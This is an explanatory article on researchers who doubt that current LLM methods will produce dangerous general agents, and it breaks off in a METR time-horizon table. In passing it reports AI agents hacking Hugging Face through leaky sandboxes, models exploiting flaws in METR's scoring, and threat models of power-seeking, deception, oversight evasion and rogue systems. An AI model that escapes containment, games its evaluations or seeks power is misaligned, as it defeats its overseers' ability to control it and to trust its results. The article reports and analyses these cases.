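# Skepticism that current AI methods will produce dangerous general agents

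## The claim and the systems it is about

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies increasingly use them to build agents, programs that take a series of actions toward a goal, using tools and reacting to the results. Some of the people who build these agents warn that later versions could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. A number of prominent researchers reject this warning because they think that present systems lack what dangerous autonomy requires, that more of the same training will not provide it, and that engineers can work out safe designs once it is clearer what a better kind of system will look like. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs.

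Paradigm skeptics think that the current AI paradigm will not yield human-level or dangerous general agents. The core of this paradigm is large neural networks that developers pretrain to predict data, tune by reinforcement learning, and run inside software that gives them tools. Researchers disagree about its exact boundaries.

### How a present system is made and run

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Whatever the network learns is stored in its weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and guesses what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this process uses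 billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nobody writes rules of grammar or physics into the network. If it learns anything about these subjects, it does so because that helped it predict the data.

Developers then tune the resulting base model, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. For a question x, the model writes an output o, containing reasoning and a final answer, and the checker returns a reward R(x, o), for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward E[R(x, o)], averaged over the outputs the model itself tends to write. If the model solves a problem in four of sixteen attempts, the update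 makes the four successful outputs more probable and the twelve failures less so. The method, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, reinforces any reasoning that yields a correct answer, including bad reasoning that happens to reach one. It also works only on tasks that the checker can score. A program can run code against tests in seconds, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a negotiation went as well as it could have.

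RL of this kind also leads models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), so writing more steps gives it more computation for a hard problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write out its reasoning answered "sugar cube", while one that did checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

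A model that answers questions well does not automatically act well as an agent. In RL for agents, which *SENTINEL* (2026) describes, the model issues a tool call, receives whatever the environment returns, and earns a reward for finishing the task or for useful steps along the way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new model, describes a version that had trained on hard standalone reasoning problems without examples of tool use. It did substantially worse than a competing model on most agent benchmarks, although both received the same introductory agent training. Adding records of tool use to the pretraining data closed much of the gap. Anyone who forecasts that more training will fail therefore has to specify what the model would be trained on.

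A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so its knowledge ends where its training data ends, and conversations with users don't add to it. For anything newer, the model depends on its context window, the text it can read at one time, which serves as its working memory. In early 2025, Carlini put the window's size at a few hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

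Laboratories are working on continual learning, which means gaining lasting new knowledge and skills from experience after release without losing old ones. In October 2026 Google researchers described a method in which a model periodically goes offline to move recent information from short-term memory into its weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as research that may or may not reach a product. In November a team from six US universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

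The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, turns it into an agent. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, say to open a file, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or the harness reaches a limit. Many harnesses also keep notes on disk and shorten the history when the context window fills up.

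### A software repair in forty tool calls

Suppose a company's software leaves orders from the last day of the month off its customers' invoices. An engineer hands the complaint to an agent that can search the code, edit files and run the company's tests. In its first eight calls, the agent searches for "invoice", opens several files and finds a function that selects orders between two dates. The function stops at midnight at the start of the last day. The agent uses two more calls to add a test that reproduces the fault. The obvious fix is to move the end date forward by one day.

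A world model, an internal representation of how things work that lets a system predict the effects of actions, would help at this point. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun described it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, or s′ = f(s, a). Here the state is the code and the action is the edit. A useful model would predict that the repair will make the annual tax report count one day twice, because the report calls the same function and already adds a day to make up for the fault. An agent without that prediction makes the edit, runs the tests and gets two new failures.

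Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out where each would lead. A planner with a world model applies f to its own predictions, s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), then s₃ = f(s₂, a₂), and so on. It does this for several candidate sequences and carries out the one that ends nearest the goal. For the invoices, a good plan is to list everything that calls the function, correct the function, remove the extra day from the tax report and only then run all the tests. Trial and error often works too, because a bad edit wastes only a few seconds and one command undoes it, but an agent that sends payments has no command to undo them.

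At call six, the agent opened a nightly script that also adds a day and has no tests. By call thirty, the context window holds thousands of lines of code and test output. If the harness has since shortened the history and dropped the details of that script, no test will fail, and the agent will report success with the script broken. When a similar complaint arrives a week later, the model starts from the same weights and has no record of what it found unless the harness saved a note. A new employee would probably remember the quirk after seeing it once. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. LeCun (2024) illustrated it in lecture slides with the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours.

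Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds on a task it can do. If each of the forty calls had an independent 99% chance of being right, and any error ruined the repair, the agent would succeed in 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of attempts. At 95% per call, it would succeed in about 13%. Real repairs can survive some errors because a model can run its code, find a mistake and correct it, as Carlini pointed out. If tests let the agent correct half its errors in the 99% case, it would succeed in about 82% of attempts, though errors like the one in the untested script would remain.

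Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from ability. They divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures cause. To score the consistency of outcomes, they run a task several times, take the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, and somebody has to check its work every time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "reliability" only for repeated performance and treats robustness as a separate property.

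### The argument in five steps

A dangerous general agent is one that can pursue goals across many domains well enough to cause catastrophic harm that people cannot stop. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers similar systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and they make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining power over people.

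Dangerous general agents are a much narrower idea than harmful AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminals already using AI in cyberattacks, chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, and developers adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. None of these requires an agent that people cannot stop. Someone can doubt that dangerous general agents are coming and still expect AI to do a great deal of damage.

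In its full form the skeptical argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous autonomy requires certain abilities, chiefly a world model, planning, continual learning, sample efficiency and reliability.
2. Present systems lack these abilities, or have them only in a weak form.
3. More scale and more training of the same kind will not supply them.
4. The methods that would supply them are far off.
5. When those methods come, engineers can design the resulting systems to be safe.

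The skeptics conclude that catastrophe from such agents is distant and that people can prevent it when the time comes. This conclusion depends on every step of the argument. If an agent could do catastrophic harm by being fast, numerous and good at writing code, its poor sample efficiency would not prevent that harm. If present systems already have the necessary abilities, or if ordinary scaling will deliver them, the danger may be near. If the missing method is two years from discovery, a correct diagnosis of LLMs implies a delay of only two years. And if the new systems prove as hard to control as the pessimists fear, the delay would not prevent the catastrophe, only postpone it.

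Experts broadly agree that an AI system would need certain abilities to be dangerous, but they disagree about which ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists autonomous planning, deception, persuasion, awareness of being under test, evasion of oversight and self-replication, among others. It does not list continual learning or sample efficiency. The difference arises because LeCun, in his slides, starts from what a teenager, a child or a house cat can do and asks what machines lack, whereas the report's list starts from what a system would need to defeat human oversight. A system might fall well short of a cat in some respects and still be able to defeat oversight. LeCun told an audience at Brown that agents unable to predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous, though he meant that they might do harm through clumsiness.

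The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supported the skeptics' view of present systems. It found early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so it does not cover the agents of 2026.

The claim that scaling will fail is the most widely held and the least proven. In an interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said flatly that scaling up LLMs will not reach human-level AI. Carlini compared scaling LLMs to building ever taller towers to reach the moon, but objected that physical laws explain why towers fail and no such law exists for LLMs. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that predicting the next token would not give a model an internal world model, a view he later gave up. He still suspected that some limit exists, but said he had no idea what it would be.

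In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten accepts the limit on current methods for the sake of argument, but disputes that dangerous general agents must therefore be far off. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years has a chance of t/(t + s) of lasting s years more. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared nine years ago. If no comparable advance has come since, the rule gives a 50% chance of one within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is crude, and it estimates when a new method will arrive, not whether that method would be sufficient. Still, skeptics who say "far off" seldom offer a better way to estimate the date. LeCun estimated at Brown that within five years researchers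 might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun wants systems that are controllable by design, with built-in objectives and guardrails. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of air travel. Carlsmith evaluated a six-premise argument for catastrophe. One premise, nearly the opposite of LeCun's view, is that it will be much harder to build powerful agents that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave it a probability of only 40%, assuming that powerful agents become feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. Even if the premise is false, companies that can design safe agents may not do so, and one in a race may ship a flawed agent instead.

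### A ceiling, a date and a probability

People on both sides switch between claiming that current methods have a ceiling, that the risk is distant, and that the risk is low. Only the first claim is about LLMs as such, and even there LeCun's position is narrower than his slogans. He calls LLMs a dead end as a route to superintelligence, according to Digital Watch, but regards them as useful technology. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he acknowledges machines will eventually surpass humans in all domains.

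A distant risk is not necessarily low. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, almost half a century ahead, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A near-term risk might also be low, if monitoring reliably caught misbehaving systems in time.

LeCun's recent statements rest mainly on the claim that risk is low. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he had "zero concerns" about the episode when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said that the agents did what their operators had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. This is a claim about engineering and oversight, and its truth doesn't depend on whether LLMs have a ceiling. Eleven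 days later in Seoul, he argued both that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over, because AI advances gradually across many fields, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Gradual progress would give people time to respond, provided that they can tell how far it has gone.

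## Why skeptics think present methods fall short

LeCun mainly objects that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Other skeptics emphasize problems with learning, or with reliability outside familiar cases. They agree that current methods lack something but disagree sharply about danger, and one of the harshest critics of LLMs also wants strict regulation.

### Foresight and the physical world

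According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that agents have to predict the consequences of their actions, that LLMs cannot do this, and that he sees no alternative to world models. His two reasons why LLMs cannot do this concern data and the training method.

The argument about data is a piece of arithmetic, which IT Home (2026) reported from an interview. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100, and it is nearly all the text that anyone can get from the public internet. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

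16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

A four-year-old has taken in as much raw data through the eyes as the largest LLMs take in from text. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The comparison probably overstates the child's advantage, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text condenses what other people have seen and thought. Developers can also train large networks on images and video, so the argument counts more clearly against relying on text than against current methods. A panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took a harder line in one chapter of its report, AAAI (2025), arguing that an agent cannot learn how to act in the world by passively observing it, whether through text or video. On that view, a system would have to act and observe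 the results.

LeCun's second reason is that LLMs handle uncertainty poorly. In a BBC interview reported in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he stood a pen on its tip and asked what would happen if he let go. A small child knows that the pen will fall, but nobody knows in which direction. LeCun said that an LLM would make a single prediction, which would probably be wrong.

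An LLM deals with uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. A program that predicts the next picture can't do this because there are too many possible pictures. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, allows 256^10,000 of them, a number with about 24,000 digits. If developers instead train the network to make one best guess, and penalise it by the squared error, the guess that scores best is the average of all the possible outcomes. For a pen that could fall in any direction, that average is a blur around the pen, which matches none of the actual falls. For this reason LeCun told the Indian summit that generative methods, which try to produce the data itself, suit language because language is discrete, but that researchers should abandon them when the aim is to understand the real world.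 He wants a system that predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out details such as the direction of the fall.

This argument explains well why predicting video is hard, but it is weaker when applied to agents that work on computers. In the software repair described earlier, the code, the edit and the test results are all text, and an LLM can assign probabilities to different test results as it does to any other words. LeCun grants that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning. An agent that did its damage through computers would be working in the kind of domain he thinks suits LLMs.

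LeCun's evidence that something is missing comes mostly from robots and cars. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. In reply, LeCun returned to his example of a teenager learning to drive. He said that Musk has billions of hours of training data, yet there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports the objections he received, which were that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a system may help with hard mathematics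 and still be unable to clear a table.

LeCun has also begun to support his position with experiments. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that he and Randall Balestriero released on 29 October. They claim to show that a small model with good training data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If other groups confirm this, it will support his view that size is a poor substitute for the right kind of learning. It would not show whether the smaller model could use its representation of the world to act.

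LeCun has dismissed LLMs more firmly on some occasions than on others. In April, at Brown, he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, on 17 June, he conceded that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). If LLMs are a slow path rather than a dead end, the amount of money and talent that companies put into them directly affects when they reach human-level intelligence.

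LeCun applied this diagnosis to the question of AI danger on 16 September at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for a slower race among the leading laboratories to avoid losing control of their systems. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that LeCun answered that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Even if LeCun is right, Amodei's fear is misplaced only if catastrophic harm requires human-like intelligence, which the case against LLMs does not establish.

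Two weeks later, in the interview with Forlini, he gave other reasons. He was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called the recent incidents with agents "totally preventable". He thinks many laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. He also said many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that gives great weight to AI's risks to humanity. He has made similar charges before and since. In April he dismissed the alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic reportedly withheld over cybersecurity concerns, as self-delusion, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that governments would ban open models, whose weights anyone can download. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*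 (2026) quotes Amodei saying in July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban.

Even if LeCun is right about people's motives, their warnings could still be correct. He also has a stake, since his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion this year on the premise that the rest of the industry is taking the wrong approach.

De Agostini (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. At VivaTech, LeCun warned that culture and democracy would be "in big trouble" if a handful of companies in Silicon Valley or China built everybody's AI assistants. His remedy is free, open models that anyone can adapt. This policy depends heavily on his view that present models cannot grow into dangerous agents. If he is right, releasing them does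 little harm and restricting them strengthens a few firms. If he is wrong, the same policy would release a dangerous agent's weights, which nobody could then recall.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs learn from the wrong source. An animal tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. An LLM in pretraining learns to predict what a person would write next, which Sutton distinguishes from learning to predict what will happen. Unlike an animal, a chatbot that gives someone bad advice doesn't learn from the result, because its weights stay the same.

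Sutton also holds that LLMs have no substantive goal. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton does not count predicting the next word as a goal because the prediction changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, he argues, no output is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from.

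Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens this objection. A coding agent in training learns from test results, which give it feedback from outside the model, though in a narrow setting. But the learning still stops when the developer releases the model, whereas Sutton wants agents that learn all their lives, with no separate training phase. Patel suggested that pretraining could provide the starting knowledge for such learning. Sutton was doubtful. He said that researchers who begin from human knowledge tend to get stuck with it, and that methods that scale with computation then overtake them, as he had also argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Patel afterwards compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still worth using to reach something better.

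Sutton's doubts about LLMs affect when and how he expects power to pass to digital intelligences or to humans augmented by technology, but he still thinks the transfer is inevitable. He argues that humanity has no single government that could enforce a common decision, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Many people who fear AI would accept each of these steps, but Sutton thinks people could regard their successors with pride, much as parents regard their children.

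Patel's own objection comes from trying to use the models. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence), he wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours building tools to help with his podcast, such as programs that tidy transcripts and pick clips. The results were passable but did not improve. He argued that a human editor would have done no better on the first day, but would have noticed what the audience liked, asked about mistakes and improved over six months. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil play only once. At the first wrong note, the teacher sends the pupil away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never held a saxophone either. Patel's point was that nobody would learn to play this way, however detailed the notes.

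Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as easily as a person does. In the same essay he explained that learning on the job would matter so much because copies of one model could work in many jobs at once and pool what they learned. If a thousand copies each worked a 40-hour week and shared everything, the model would gain 40,000 hours of experience that week, about twenty years of full-time work for one person. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent in effect, even with no further advance in algorithms.

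By December 2025 he had softened this view. He now expected continual learning to develop gradually, as learning from examples in the context window had, with weak versions within about a year and human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years away. He therefore no longer expected the first laboratory to succeed to pull far ahead of the others. He also noted that models were becoming more impressive as quickly as optimists had forecast, but more useful only as quickly as pessimists had forecast. The revision matters for the question of danger because gradual progress, unlike a sudden jump, could give other people a chance to see what was coming.

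Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the vision team for Tesla's self-driving software, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He said agents lacked lasting memory, could not use a computer well, and handled too little besides text. He also sharply criticized reinforcement learning because it rewards a model's mistaken steps along with its correct ones whenever the final answer is correct, though he still thought it was better than earlier methods.

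His experience at Tesla shaped his estimate. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine". Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and he estimated that the team had got through two or three nines in his five years there. He expected similarly slow, laborious progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in software, where a single error can leak millions of people's private data.

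Karpathy had given careful reasons for patience, but his view of programming agents changed within months. In the October interview he said they had been of little use for an unusual project he had just finished. In January 2026 he wrote that over a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. In February he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since. But this change concerns programming, where tests catch many errors and the programmer reads the result, and it is weak evidence about whether a model can keep what it learns.

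On risk, he told Patel that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of control and understanding. People would layer automated systems on one another until nobody understood the whole, and he could imagine competing autonomous systems, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. A slow timeline does not remove this risk, because the loss of control he described would be gradual.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, objects that LLMs generalize far worse than people. In November 2025 he described to Patel how a coding model, asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one and then brings back the first when the user points this out. Yet the same model scores very well on hard tests. He explained the gap by comparing two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of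 the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He thought the second would probably have the better career, and that present models resemble the first, only more so. He suggested that developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind, which makes the models' skills narrow.

Sutskever concluded that the years from about 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research had begun. He thought a hundred times more computation would make a difference but would not transform the models. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Headlines about the interview tend to leave out his clarification shortly afterwards that scaling will keep producing improvements, although something important will still be missing.

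He expects the missing piece to be dangerous. He imagines a system like a very able and eager teenager who does not yet know any job but could learn all of them, and many copies of it could work across the economy. He said that the whole problem with AGI is its power, that it would be good to find a way to limit the most powerful systems, and that developers should aim for an AI that cares about sentient life. He had planned to build superintelligence without releasing anything along the way, but now placed more importance on showing people powerful AI in stages, because most of them cannot imagine it until they see it.

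### Reliability outside familiar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, has made a version of Sutskever's complaint since the 1990s. In one early experiment, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the last output digit never had to be 1 during training. The networks copied new even numbers well but failed on odd ones. A person who sees a few examples usually guesses that the output equals the input and applies that rule to every number. Marcus argued that the networks had learned the pattern of their examples without learning the rule.

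LLMs can now copy an odd number, but Marcus holds that the same failure appears on larger problems. In June 2025 he cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the method is the same for every n. Models that did well with a few discs failed as the number rose, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Critics replied that a model asked to write out every move may run out of room, since ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, and that a model allowed to write a program could solve the puzzle at once. The criticism has force. The puzzle shows that a model on its own executes long procedures badly, which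 matters less if its harness lets it run code.

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs that apply explicit rules, and he has since said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fits this description. He thinks AI can be dangerous even if it is weak at abstraction. In a March 2023 essay, *AI Risk ≠ AGI Risk*, he argued that there was much to fear whether or not superintelligence was near, because companies were putting mediocre and unreliable AI into wide use, with access to the internet and to millions of people. That month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May he testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and asked for independent scientists to review systems before release and for a new agency with the power to recall them. Marcus and LeCun agree that LLMs won't reach human-level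 intelligence, but they draw opposite conclusions about the danger, because Marcus thinks an incompetent system can be dangerous if it is used in the wrong place.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their skepticism less on permanent limits of LLMs than on the time it takes to put AI to use. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) separates three processes that forecasts tend to combine: advances in methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Each has its own speed, and adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm. Their example is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported good accuracy, but outside researchers found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures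 like this make organizations cautious. Each step added to an agent's task is another chance for error, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliability to hold back agents too. They think AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of danger on the distinction between ability and power. In their view, even a very capable system can do only what people give it the means to do. Companies can audit it, limit its permissions, monitor it, and install shutdown mechanisms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such control to make up a growing share of human work. In the story of an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible, the system follows its orders too literally. They argue that such a system would fail at small errands long before anyone put it in charge of anything, so commercial incentives would filter it out.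 They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and want policy to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of society to absorb many kinds of shock. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers because this would create single points of failure.

The argument is strong for hospitals but weak for AI laboratories, because a developer can run its own agents in large numbers without waiting for cautious customers, as OpenAI did with the agents that hacked Hugging Face. The paperclip argument also covers only systems whose faults show early. Customers would not screen out a system that behaved well in small matters but badly once it had power.

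Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged part of this in November 2025, when they published a statement of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that no one has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that companies should not hand it critical decisions. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is near and how much warning there would be. The calm outlook of *AI as Normal Technology* therefore depends on change being slow.

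### How common the doubt is

The most cited evidence on researchers' opinions is the survey that accompanied the AAAI report. In it, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to Landymore in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and slightly more than half were in North America.

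The 76% may represent few people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent roughly 110 to 200 people. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer these questions. Most respondents also worked at universities rather than at the companies that train the largest models, so they may have been freer of commercial pressure or known less about unreleased systems.

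The question's wording matters more, because it covered all current approaches, not just LLMs, but asked only about scaling them. Sutskever, who thinks that something important is missing and that a human-like learner may be five years off, could honestly have answered "very unlikely". So could someone who expected a single new training technique to supply what was missing next year. The result shows wide agreement that scaling is not enough, but it is weak evidence about how long the rest will take. AAAI also published it in March 2025, so the respondents had not seen the coding agents that changed Karpathy's habits the following winter.

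Other answers show that the doubters disagree about what is missing. Nearly 62% of respondents to the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position. Three-quarters of respondents to the questions on embodiment thought it important for the future of AI research, which is closer to LeCun's. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel named long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events as the main gaps, and also cited weak causal reasoning and a poor grasp of physical reality.

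Most respondents (77%) still put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety says that LLMs have made some once-futuristic worries about control current, and calls present methods of aligning AI with human wishes extremely brittle. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and found a similar mixture of doubt that such systems are imminent and concern about their risks. In aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad.

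## The rapid growth of agent abilities since 2023

Critics of the skeptics mostly point to the tasks that agents now complete, rather than arguing over each missing ability in turn. In March 2023, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes about half the time. Three years later, the best model did as well on tasks that take a person two working days. Developers made this progress within the current paradigm.

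Two days of software work usually involves a long series of repairs like the one to the invoices, each with side effects to track. If a model can do this half the time, it may have some working form of planning and memory, which would undermine the skeptics' description of present systems. Otherwise, long tasks must need less planning and memory than skeptics supposed, which would undermine their list of what dangerous autonomy requires.

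### How METR measures a time horizon

These figures come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

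METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. Each agent then attempts every task six times independently, and a program scores the results. Models sometimes earn a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so human reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them.

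METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from certain success to certain failure as tasks get longer. The curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes; Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For a task of length t, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Fitting the curve gives values for h and β. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. With only two parameters, the curve cannot fit both ends separately, and METR (2026) warned in a note on the measure's limits that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model has improved on very hard tasks.

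The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An agent does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. The measure is therefore relevant to the skeptics' doubt that models can handle long chains of dependent steps.

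### From minutes to days

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The table gives its figures for five models, followed by figures for two it measured later.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
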